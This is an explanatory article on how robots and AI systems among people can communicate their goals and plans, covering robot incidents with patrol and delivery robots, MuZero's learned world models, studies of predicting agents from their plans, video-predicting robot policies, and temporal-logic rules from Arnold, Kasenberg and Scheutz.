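# How robots and other AI systems among people can state their goals and plans

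## What it means for a machine to state its purpose

Robots now deliver meals along city pavements, patrol parks and move about grocery shops, and most of the people they meet have had no training with them. To decide whether to wait, walk around a robot or ask it for help, these people need to know what it is trying to do and what it will do next. A robot can convey this information in speech, on a screen, with lights or through the way it moves. Researchers in human–robot interaction study how people and robots behave around each other, and those in explainable AI look for ways to make the decisions of AI systems understandable.

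In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) drew on two incidents from 2019 to argue that robots among people must give such an answer explicitly.

### A patrol robot and a delivery robot

When a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, a woman named Cogo Guebara pressed the emergency button on a patrol robot several times. (Arnold and colleagues place the scene on a boardwalk in Santa Clarita, but press reports and the robot's manufacturer put the robot in Huntington Park.) According to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, the robot asked her to step aside and continued along its preprogrammed path, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. Someone eventually phoned 911, and a woman from the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head. The robot was marked POLICE, but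 its button connected callers to Knightscope, the company that operated it.

The other incident happened in Pittsburgh that October. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp, the slope that lets wheels pass from road to pavement. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that the robot had not crossed with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got off the road by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp.

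It is still not quite clear why the robot stood there. Arnold and colleagues write that Starship had designed it to wait on the ramp for the crossing light. But according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), Starship's spokesman said that its robots wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at this one intersection. Neither account explains why the robot stayed there while other pedestrians crossed, unless it was waiting to cross a different street. Ackerman, who was in the road, could not find out why it wasn't moving.

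Arnold and colleagues suggest that the patrol robot state its general role and tasks, perhaps before anyone asks, along with the rules that confine it to certain paths and the fact that only an authorised city official could redirect it. Guebara needed a shorter message saying that the button did not reach the police and to call 911 instead. A notice that the robot was waiting and would not leave the ramp until a given signal could have helped Ackerman if she could see it from the far side of the street, where she could still have chosen another ramp. Once she had reached the kerb, the robot backing away would have helped her more than any explanation.

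### Goal, plan and purpose

A goal is a state of the world that a system acts to bring about, such as a meal at a customer's door. A plan is the sequence or structure of actions for reaching it, such as driving down the avenue, waiting at the corner and crossing on the signal. Purpose is broader and covers what an action or a whole deployment is for, including how a task fits among the system's other tasks. The purpose of waiting at the corner is to cross safely, and the purpose of the deployment in Pittsburgh was to bring students food from campus vendors.

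People can describe the purpose of a single robot deployment in several ways. CBS Los Angeles' *RoboCop Reporting For Duty In Huntington Park* reported that the city's police wanted the robot to watch public areas when officers were elsewhere. In *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020), the manufacturer, Knightscope, listed deterrence, live video, and messages and greetings in English and Spanish. Arnold and colleagues say the robot was there to patrol and to advise residents not to litter. When the police department reviewed the robot's first months, it counted crime reports, arrests and citations, which suggests that litter was a side task.

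These accounts can all be true at once, but a robot could still mislead people by stating the most ambitious one. If the robot had said "I keep this park safe," Guebara would have had one more reason to press the button. A useful statement of purpose therefore has to include what the machine cannot do. Somebody also has to keep the statement up to date, because the machine's abilities can change. According to Knightscope, the button did reach the police department's dispatchers by February 2020.

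### Three demands on an explanation

Arnold and colleagues hold that people can ask three things about a robot's action: how the decision came about (the causal demand), what the action was for (the purposive demand) and which norms or social constraints it respected (the normative demand). A slightly expanded version of one of their examples shows how the answers differ. A robot with a low battery heads for its charging station, finds a child standing in front of the station, and stops.

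The causal answer covers the processes inside the robot and the surroundings as the robot registered them. The battery reading was low, the sensors detected an obstacle in front of the charger, the planning software found no path that kept a safe distance, and the motors stayed off.

The purposive answer is that the robot is waiting for the way to clear so it can reach the charger, and that it needs the charge for its remaining tasks. From this answer, a parent can foresee that the robot will roll into the spot where the child is standing as soon as the child steps away.

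In the normative answer, the robot cites a rule against risking a collision with a person and adds that this rule outranks recharging. Arnold and colleagues point out that if the robot doesn't mention an obstacle, people see only a failure to recharge. They also distinguish the normative answer from a justification. It reports which rule shaped the action but does not settle whether the robot or its maker deserves blame.

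Explanations matter at least as much when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot drops a cup. Its gripper may have slipped, or it may have let go because its software misread an instruction. An onlooker sees the same broken cup either way, and can tell which happened only by knowing what the robot was trying to do. The two faults also need different repairs, since a better gripper won't fix software that misreads instructions.

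### Forms of explanation, and faithfulness

The three demands concern what a listener wants to know, but explanations also differ in form. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions that fit robots well. A purposive explanation, which psychologists and philosophers also call teleological, cites a goal, as in "the car slowed to let her cross". A mechanistic explanation cites prior causes, as in "the car slowed because the sensor detected her". A counterfactual explanation describes how things would have gone if something had been different. Gyevnar and colleagues add that people often give only a description instead, as in "the car stopped because it ground to a halt".

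A counterfactual can answer any of the three demands, depending on what the speaker changes. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the circumstances and identifies a cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action and reveals the reason for stopping without naming a goal. A speaker can also change the rule, as in "If the robot's rules had let it brush past people, it would have reached its charger."

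Many requests for an explanation are implicitly contrastive questions of the form "why X instead of F?", where F, the foil, is the action that the system did not take. Arnold and colleagues imagine a bystander asking the patrol robot why it won't call the police. Calling the police is the foil, so even an accurate reply about litter would not answer the question.

An explanation in any form is faithful if it reports what determined the action, rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. An odd example comes from Chicago, where a Serve Robotics delivery robot went through the glass of a bus shelter in March 2026. Serve's chief executive blamed three sensors failing at once, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). A few weeks later the company hung an advertisement on the repaired shelter, written in the first person as the robot,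 that apologised with a pun and promised to do better. This is harmless enough as advertising, but a robot could play similar words through its own loudspeaker, and Arnold and colleagues object to that when nothing in the control software corresponds to the words. Their example is a robot that hurts someone and pleads that it was only trying to help. They call the plea crass and manipulative if no rule or representation of helping guides the robot's behaviour.

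An observer can predict a robot correctly without having a faithful explanation of it. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not make the pole that tall. Similarly, an observer may learn to anticipate a robot's turns from their pattern without knowing what produces them.

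### What people assume when a robot states nothing

People ascribe goals to machines even before the machines state any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this habit the intentional stance, and *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines it as a strategy of prediction and explanation. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer usually does this. She has not read the program, so she assumes that it is trying to win and considers what a good move would be. Dennett counts anything that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

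The method works well on chess computers but can fail with a robot on a pavement. In September 2025 a delivery robot in West Hollywood kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then braked, and he ran into it. "The way that it moved just seemed really intentional," he said, as quoted in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). This robot also belonged to Serve Robotics, which gave a different account. The company said that a safety system meant to help the robot yield, by predicting where pedestrians intend to go, had steered it into his way. The robot then stopped dead because it sensed a person close by. Chaney was accelerating to get around it at that moment.

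The goal he ascribed to the robot fitted its movements but was the opposite of the one its makers had given it. A warning about the next step of its plan, that it was about to stop, would have served him better than a statement of its goal. "I am giving way to you" would have described what the robot was designed to do, but it would have been false about what was happening on the pavement.

### Why a goal predicts behaviour in new situations

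Stating a machine's goal is useful because it helps people predict what the machine will do in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. A woman might drive home by the same road every evening. A neighbour who has noted her turns can predict tomorrow's drive only if that road stays open. If roadworks close it, anyone who knows that she is going home can still use a map to work out which other road she is likely to take. Gyevnar and colleagues explain this in causal terms. The intention to get home is a robust cause, which means that it brings about the same result when background conditions change.

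The neighbour needs to know more than the driver's goal to make this prediction. He has to know which roads are available and whether she has heard about the closure, because if she hasn't, she will drive up to the barrier first. He also assumes she will follow certain rules, such as not cutting across a playing field. Strangers tend to lack these additional facts about robots. Guebara made a sensible inference from the word POLICE on a robot, and she was roughly right about its purpose but wrong about its abilities.

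Arnold and colleagues add that a statement of purpose relates one task to others. If a robot says it is searching one corner of a room to find a ball, a listener can infer that it would have searched the opposite corner if someone had put the ball there. The listener could not infer this from a record of the robot's movements.

### Operators, users and bystanders

How much of this a person already knows depends on their relation to the machine. An operator runs or supervises the system and can change what it does. A user gives it a task or receives the result. A bystander is near it but neither owns nor operates it, and can usually judge it only by its appearance and movements. In Pittsburgh, Starship was the operator, the students who would order food were the users, and Ackerman was a bystander. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, told The Pitt News that the robots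 stood several feet below her reach. She therefore could not be a customer, but the robots could still block her way.

These roles can shift within seconds. Guebara tried to become a user by pressing the button, but the robot kept treating her as an obstacle. Operators can also help cause a crash. Two days after the Serve crash in Chicago, a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, hit a different bus shelter. GRASP Lab reported Coco's explanation that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around a post by going through the shelter. If the robot had explained the crash only in terms of its own software, it would have left out the operator's decision.

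### Before the action or after it

Arnold and colleagues give the example of a hospital delivery robot that announces in a corridor, "This is for the fourth floor." Staff can then make room for it, or answer that the third floor needs the delivery first, and the robot can change course. Telling people about a plan beforehand gives them a chance to adjust to it or object. Explaining an action afterwards has other uses, such as repair, assigning blame and deciding whether to trust the machine next time.

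Companies have mostly explained their robots' behavior after the event. One Monday in the late summer of 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding the pavement. By that Friday, the company had explained that a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The runner had needed to know on Monday which way they would go. The delay was a nuisance for her, but Arnold and colleagues observe that for someone in Ackerman's position, an explanation after the event may come too late to prevent harm. They do not want robots to talk constantly, though. People pass each other in corridors without speaking, and a robot need not explain every small turn it makes to avoid them.

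### The thesis of Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz

They hold that a robot which interacts with people must communicate its plans or purposes explicitly, and that it is not enough for observers to be able to ascribe plans to it. Its statements must correspond to the causes, goals and rules that really produce its behaviour. The robot must also make them while the listener can still use them, in a form that suits what she already knows. They contrast such robots with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a world model of each game it plays, which it uses to predict what follows from an action. MuZero only has to win, so it does not need to convey that model to anyone. For robots in shared spaces, they propose writing goals and norms into the system as explicit logical statements, from which it can compute both its actions and its answers. They concede that some systems may be unfit for busy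 social settings, at least without a person alongside who can say with authority what the machine can and cannot do.

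## World models learned for games and what they can tell people

In 2019 DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented MuZero, the program that Arnold and colleagues contrast with robots in shared spaces. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level, but it simulated moves ahead using rules supplied by its programmers. MuZero has to learn what follows from a move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. Its median score on 57 Atari video games was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score.

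### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero consists of three neural networks and a search procedure that uses them. The representation function, h, takes the observations so far (board positions or screen images) and turns them into a list of numbers, the hidden state:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action. It predicts the immediate reward, such as points scored, and the next hidden state:

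(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

The prediction function, f, takes any hidden state and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible next action a probability, and the value estimates how well the game will go from there:

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The subscript k counts imagined steps. The program can follow a line of play several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without using the real game.

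Before each real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many such lines and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends through a tree of possible actions. At every branch the program takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value that the search has found after the action, N is the number of times the search has tried an action, and the sum is over all the actions b available at that point. The factor c sets how much weight the policy gets. An action that the policy favours gets a bonus, which shrinks as the search keeps trying that action. When a simulation reaches a new position, g computes the hidden state and f computes its value, and the search includes that value in the averages of all the actions that led there. MuZero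 ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picked an action with a probability that depended on how often the search had tried it.

For training, the program stores the games it has played. It takes a position from one of them, applies h once, then applies g for K steps using the actions that it really took, and compares its predictions with what happened. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. Training minimises this sum:

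l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy. The observed reward is u. The value target z is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the rest. The policy target π comes from the tree search. The last term (with a different constant c) only keeps the network's weights θ small.

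No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the board or screen. If a pawn made no difference to rewards, values or good moves, the hidden state could omit it without raising the loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the network to use its capacity for the information needed for planning. They did not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to let anyone reconstruct the picture.

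A chess player could still learn something from MuZero's search. The lines in the tree are sequences of ordinary moves, and because she knows the rules, she can replay them on her own board to see the positions that the hidden states do not show. This would not work for a robot on a pavement, because its lines would be sequences of motor commands, and a passer-by would have no rules for working out where the robot expects the pedestrians to be after the fourth command.

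### What researchers found in the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. They trained MuZero with the decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a board game in which the first player to line up five stones wins) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder drew the stones correctly for positions like those MuZero had met late in training. It drew the Atari screens with some errors, such as blurred ghosts in Ms. Pacman and a missing ball in Breakout. The ball may be missing because the decoder is weak at drawing small objects, since a program could hardly play Breakout well without tracking the ball.

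The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead. In the board games, they were sharp for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. In Atari, predictions still followed the real game five steps ahead, which is also how far ahead MuZero is trained to predict, but much longer ones drifted away from it.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the program, which pushed the hidden states towards something a decoder can draw. The original 2019 MuZero had no such pressure, so their pictures are better evidence of what a designer can obtain than of what that version contained. Adding the decoder did little harm to playing strength. With it, MuZero rated 1,089 at Go, against 1,000 without it, on the Elo scale that chess players use. It scored 359 against 383 at Breakout, 4,529 against 3,733 at Ms. Pacman and about 20 either way at Pong. The gain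 at Go may be noise, because other settings of the decoder produced ratings from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

MuZero does not have access to the game's rules during its search, so when a whole Gomoku search tree was decoded, it included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoder produced blurred images of these positions, but the value estimate still showed a win for Black. In general, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. A program that described its search tree to people would sometimes report impossible events, even when its chosen move was good.

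Quoting a single line of play as the reason for a move could also mislead people. Guei and colleagues found that errors in Go partly cancel out when the search averages over many imagined positions, since it overrates some and underrates others. These averages determine the move. An explanation such as "I played here because you would have answered there" would cite only one line out of hundreds, and that line might contain an error that averaging it with the others had offset.

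He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2024), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 10 to play Breakout, saving copies at several stages. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the actions earned. The error was close to zero over a step or two but grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own habitual behaviour, on which the model had trained.

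In all three tasks, He and colleagues also found that the model's errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better behaviour that the same agent learned later. He and colleagues then removed the policy's influence on the search, so that it tried all actions evenly, and estimated values by random play inside the model. This kind of search found good actions with a perfect simulator, but with MuZero's own model it partly worked for the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. They concluded that the policy both saves time and keeps the search away from actions for which the model is inaccurate.

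The foil in a contrastive question is often an action that the program was unlikely to take, and MuZero's estimates are least reliable for such actions. A report that cites MuZero's estimate that the foil would turn out badly could be faithful, since that estimate did affect the choice, and still be wrong about the game.

### Predicting an agent from its plan

A flawed plan may still help an observer predict what the system will do next. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much such plans help. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The character cannot pull boxes, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable, so players have to think ahead.

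Four agents each trained on 25 million moves. MuZero used a world model to plan by tree search. Thinker also had a world model but learned for itself how to use it. DRC had no world model, but its network plays better when given more computing steps per move, which its inventors took as a sign of planning inside the network. IMPALA had no world model and showed no signs of planning.

Chung and colleagues then trained a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions. In the baseline condition, the predictor received only the current state of the puzzle and the agent's current action. In the other condition, it also received information from inside the agent: the line of play MuZero's search had visited most often, everything Thinker had simulated, or the activity of certain network layers in DRC and IMPALA. A forecast counted as correct only if all five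 actions were right.

With 50,000 training examples, adding the plan to the baseline information raised the predictor's accuracy on MuZero from 40% to 87%. The gain for Thinker was similar. For DRC and IMPALA, adding their network activity helped only moderately. MuZero searches again at every step, so it can abandon its plan after one move if the next search finds a better line. A forecast based on the plan can then be wrong, even though MuZero did have that plan when the predictor received it.

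Chung and colleagues gave MuZero the type of world model that Thinker uses, instead of the opaque hidden states of the 2019 program. They trained this model to predict the full picture of the puzzle, including details with no effect on the score. The 87% therefore applies to a MuZero with a readable model. The predictor was also a neural network with up to 50,000 examples to learn from, and a pedestrian who meets a robot once is in a very different position.

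#### Predicting events

People near a robot often care less about its exact movements than about whether it will end up in a particular place. Chung and colleagues also tested this kind of forecast. They painted one random empty tile blue, which had no meaning for the agents, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored the forecasts by F1, which falls when the predictor raises false alarms or misses real events.

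The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these forecasts considerably, but the network activity of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues think DRC and IMPALA gave no improvement probably because the blue tile never affected the reward, so these agents may not have represented it. The world models of MuZero and Thinker had learned to draw everything, including the tile.

For a delivery robot, a kerb ramp could be like the blue tile. If the robot gets no reward for noticing where the ramp begins, its internal state may contain no trace of the ramp, and then no method of reading that state could warn a wheelchair user that the robot is about to block the ramp. Chung and colleagues make a similar, more general point that an explicit world model lets designers decide what the system has to keep track of, even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

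#### Simulation, and a degraded world model

Chung and colleagues also ran copies of the DRC and IMPALA agents inside a separately trained world model and watched what they did for five steps. This predicted both actions and events better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. The world model was almost a perfect copy of Sokoban, so the agents behaved in it much as they did in the real game.

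They then made the world model worse in three ways, each of which caused characteristic errors in the predicted pictures. When they shrank the network, the pictures showed a box being pushed through a wall, and the blue tile disappeared. When they made the game replace a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which the model could not foresee, the character gradually faded from the picture. When they displayed the character up to one step away from its true position, it vanished.

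A poor world model generally harmed forecasts of actions less when they came from the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when they came from simulating DRC and IMPALA. An agent can still follow a plan it made with a poor model, so the plan remains a good guide to its actions. A simulated agent in a poor model sees images unlike any it trained on and may start to behave oddly. For forecasts about the blue tile, neither method was consistently better, since a plan for the next five actions helps little if the model is wrong about where they lead. The tests used only one trained agent of each type.

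A robot with a mediocre world model might accurately announce "I am going to turn left and then drive forward". A bystander would rather hear "I will not come near you", but the accuracy of that statement would depend on how good the model is.

### Games, coordination and shared space

Arnold and colleagues point out that MuZero only has to win and that its modelling is confined to a board or a video game. Everyone at a chessboard also knows the program's goal, because the rules fix it. MuZero would presumably win less often if it announced its plans to an opponent.

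Some other games do not fit this argument. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everybody's cards except their own, and the players may exchange only a limited number of hints. A program could reason perfectly about the cards and still ruin the game if its partners could not work out what its hints meant. In Diplomacy, players who command the armies of European powers negotiate in private before they all reveal their orders at once. An army often needs another player's support to advance, and the supporter must write down exactly which move he is supporting, so somebody has to tell him the plan beforehand. The condition for winning is as fixed and public in Diplomacy as it is in chess. A known score therefore does not remove the need to communicate. (Diplomacy also rewards lying, so a player's stated plan need not be the real one.)

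Bridge is even closer to the situation on a pavement, because even the people a program is trying to beat have a right to an explanation. Partners describe their cards to each other through bids, and the rules entitle their opponents to ask what a bid means.

Some physical robots have nobody to inform. A welding robot in a locked cage may share a building with hundreds of people, but as long as the cage stays shut, none of them has to decide anything based on its next movement. Whether a system has people to inform therefore doesn't depend simply on whether it acts in a game or in physical space. Arnold and colleagues partly acknowledge this. Their requirement that an explanation match the machine's internal operation applies to systems "whose actions need to be explained for ongoing coordination".

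A machine ought to state its plans when people's decisions depend on them and its operator has a reason, or a duty, to help those people decide well. This is perhaps a better test than whether the person and the machine are coordinating on a joint task. Cogo Guebara had no joint task with the patrol robot in Huntington Park, but she briefly depended on it and had to decide whether to look for help elsewhere. A chess player's best move also depends on MuZero's reply, but she has no claim to MuZero's help in choosing well. Both conditions hold between partners in Hanabi and for almost everyone who meets a delivery robot.

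Robots in shared spaces face a difficulty that games lack. In Hanabi, the rules determine who the partners are, what they already know and which hints are possible. A robot on a pavement has to find out who needs to know something, and the strangers it meets may not know its goal.

### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

MuZero has an explicit world model because its designers built one in. Many robots have no explicit world model and go straight from camera images and instructions to movements, but they may still have expectations about the world to report. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have such expectations.

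Their setting is an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to another state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the length of the longest series. The agent receives a goal and acts. It does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it only has to succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of every one of these probabilities, with an error of at most

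|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.03 at depth 501. An agent's behaviour contains a better model if the agent can handle longer goals and fails less often.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely a crossing light is to turn green within ten seconds after a robot presses the button. She gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can turn left first and succeed if the light turns green in time on at most 60 of its next 100 presses, or turn right first and succeed if the light does so on more than 60. A competent robot chooses the direction that is more likely to succeed. The investigator repeats the offer with other thresholds and notes where the robot switches direction. If it switches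 at around 70, the light turns green in time on about 70% of presses. The robot never stated this number, but it could not have chosen well without something equivalent to it.

The proof does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. They also tested a simple version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents managed deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can observe only part of their environment, as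 is normal for robots.

The theorem is consistent with what He and colleagues found in MuZero, because each of their agents had trained for a single goal, the score in one game, while Richens and colleagues assume competence at many goals. The bound also allows the estimate to be wrong by a large factor when P is small, so a capable agent need not have learned much about rare events. This matters on a street, where rare events for a delivery robot might include a wheelchair user trying to get off the road at the ramp where the robot is waiting.

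The result proves that the information is present in the agent's behaviour but, as Richens and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the agent uses a model to plan. An explanation drawn from the recovered model could therefore describe the crossing correctly but misrepresent how the agent chose its actions.

A world model also contains no goal. Richens and colleagues describe how a goal, a world model and a policy (the way an agent acts) are related. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, while their own method recovers the model from the policy and the goal. A different problem is to work out the goal from a policy and a model, which is roughly what bystanders have to do when a robot does not state its goal.

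### Predicted video in current robots

Since about 2023, robot developers have been adapting video generators, AI models that make clips from written descriptions, to predict what a robot's camera will see. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of prediction that such systems combine. A policy predicts which action to take, a forward model predicts the result of an action, and an inverse dynamics model infers which action would produce a given change in the scene. A world action model is a robot policy that couples the choice of movements to a prediction of future images. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes four designs for these models, which differ in whether they produce a picture of the predicted future that a person could look at.

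| Design | What the robot computes while acting | Is there a picture to show? |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine, then execute | A video of the task, then the movements that would produce it | Yes |
| Video features | Intermediate features of a video model, without finished images | No |
| Joint generation | Images and movements together | Yes |
| Auxiliary prediction | Movements only, because the video part can be dropped after training | No |

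NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, uses the imagine-then-execute design. Its maker, 1X, offers it for $20,000 in an early-access programme with priority delivery in 2026, according to The Robot Report. In January, 1X (2026) described how the robot turns a request into movement. A video model uses the request and a picture of the room to generate five seconds of video of NEO doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then works out the movements that would take the robot from one frame to the next, and NEO carries them out. The developers took a video model trained on internet video and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of robot data.

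Each video shows what NEO is about to do, in a form anyone can understand. Sometimes it shows a mistake before the robot makes it. When 1X asked the robot to pull out a tissue, the model occasionally generated a video of NEO picking up the whole box, and the robot almost never succeeded when it acted on a bad video. Generating eight videos and carrying out the best one raised the success rate on this task from 30% to 45%. 1X notes that either a person or software could choose the best video.

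In 1X's account, annotators watch these videos and accept or reject each one according to whether the movement is physically plausible, completes the task and suits NEO's body. The company uses their verdicts to compare training methods. 1X does not describe a screen or app that would show an owner the video before NEO moves. A preview looks feasible at home, since the video is generated before the movement begins and an owner who saw the robot reach for the box in it could stop the robot. It would be much less useful on a pavement, because the video model takes 11 seconds to generate its five seconds of video and the inverse dynamics model takes another second, by which time the pedestrians in the picture would have moved on.

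Faster designs tend to drop the predicted video. *MoWAM* (2026) describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but skips that step when the robot acts. MoWAM itself still makes a prediction when the robot acts, but only of the robot's own motion, in compact form. That might be enough to draw a path on a screen or on the floor, though it would leave out what the robot expects other people to do. *ZimaBlue* (2026) lists delay and drift among the weaknesses of the imagine-then-act approach. Drift occurs when the robot carries on with a plan while the real scene departs from the imagined one.

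According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), most robot systems that generate a picture of the predicted future use it only to produce their actions. The exception it names, FFDC, also compares the prediction with the camera image as the robot moves. If the two no longer match well enough for the remaining actions to be trustworthy, the robot carries out fewer of them or plans again. The same comparison could in principle trigger a warning to people nearby that the robot's last announcement no longer holds.

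Predicted videos would also need some correction before people relied on them. 1X found that its videos tend to be too optimistic about finishing the task, and that the real robot can reach too far or not far enough even when the video shows a success. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites a similar result from a benchmark, MiraBench, in which convincing videos can fail to show the effect of a disturbance that would make the real action fail. In designs that generate images and movements together, the two may also not match. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) introduces a score for their consistency and applies it to two such systems, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA. An optimistic preview is worse than none, because a person who watched a clip of a robot safely setting down a cup of tea would have good reason to leave her hand on the table.

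A video also shows only the next few seconds of a plan. A five-second video of NEO reaching for a glass does not show whether it will wash the glass or bring it to somebody. The owner knows because she made the request, but a visitor in the kitchen would learn more from the written request that started the video than from the video itself.

Zhang and colleagues also describe neural-symbolic world models, in which a network turns the scene into a list of true or false facts, such as whether the glass is in the sink. The model predicts these facts instead of images or unreadable hidden states. Each of the robot's skills has conditions that must hold before the robot can use it and effects that follow when it does. Zhang and colleagues say these models let robots plan tasks with many steps in a way that people can interpret. If the robot also records its goal, it can explain an action with the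 same facts it used to choose it, as in "I am moving the chair because it blocks the way to the sink."

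## Working out an answer to "why" from explicit goals

A robot can compute an explanation from its goals only if its software represents them in a form it can reason with. Arnold and colleagues write goals and norms as formulas in temporal logic, and their robot answers "why?" by comparing what it did with the best alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses a tree of goals, subgoals and actions, and his program picks out the beliefs and preferences that led the agent to choose one branch. Either kind of explanation can be faithful, provided the robot uses those formulas or that tree to choose its actions.

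### Rules with "always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If φ is a statement such as "the robot is holding the watch", Gφ means φ is true now and always will be, and Fφ means φ is true now or eventually will be. Two more operators stand for "at the next step" and "until". A goal usually uses "eventually", because the robot has to achieve it once, while a norm usually uses "always" or "never".

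Arnold and colleagues demonstrate their method in ShopWorld, a simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot has enough money for only one. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave the shop. It has two rules:

∀x. F( holding(x) ∧ leftStore )

∀x. G¬( holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore )

The symbol ∀x means "for every item x", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Under the first rule, the robot should eventually be outside the shop holding every item. Under the second, it must never be outside holding an item it has not bought.

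The robot cannot fully satisfy the first rule without breaking the second. In ordinary logic, a rule about every item fails completely if it fails for one, so leaving with the glasses would be no better than leaving with nothing. Arnold and colleagues therefore use their own extension of temporal logic, violation enumeration language, which counts the items for which a rule fails. In effect, the first rule becomes "leave with as many items as possible".

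Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot will not break a higher-priority rule even once to avoid any number of violations of a lower-priority one. Arnold and colleagues compare this to a party, where nobody would kill a guest to avoid having to remember his name, however often they might forget it. Weights apply between rules of equal priority and work like an exchange rate. If rules i and j have weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the robot prefers kᵢ violations of rule i to kⱼ violations of rule j exactly when

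kᵢwᵢ < kⱼwⱼ

In ShopWorld, the rule against theft has the higher priority, so the weights make no difference. The robot compares outcomes by the number of stolen items first and uses the number of missing items only to break ties.

| What the robot does before it leaves | Items stolen | Items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Takes nothing | 0 | 2 |
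| Buys the watch and takes the glasses unpaid | 1 | 0 |
| Takes both unpaid | 2 | 0 |

The first two outcomes are equally good, and Arnold and colleagues assume that the robot happens to buy the glasses.

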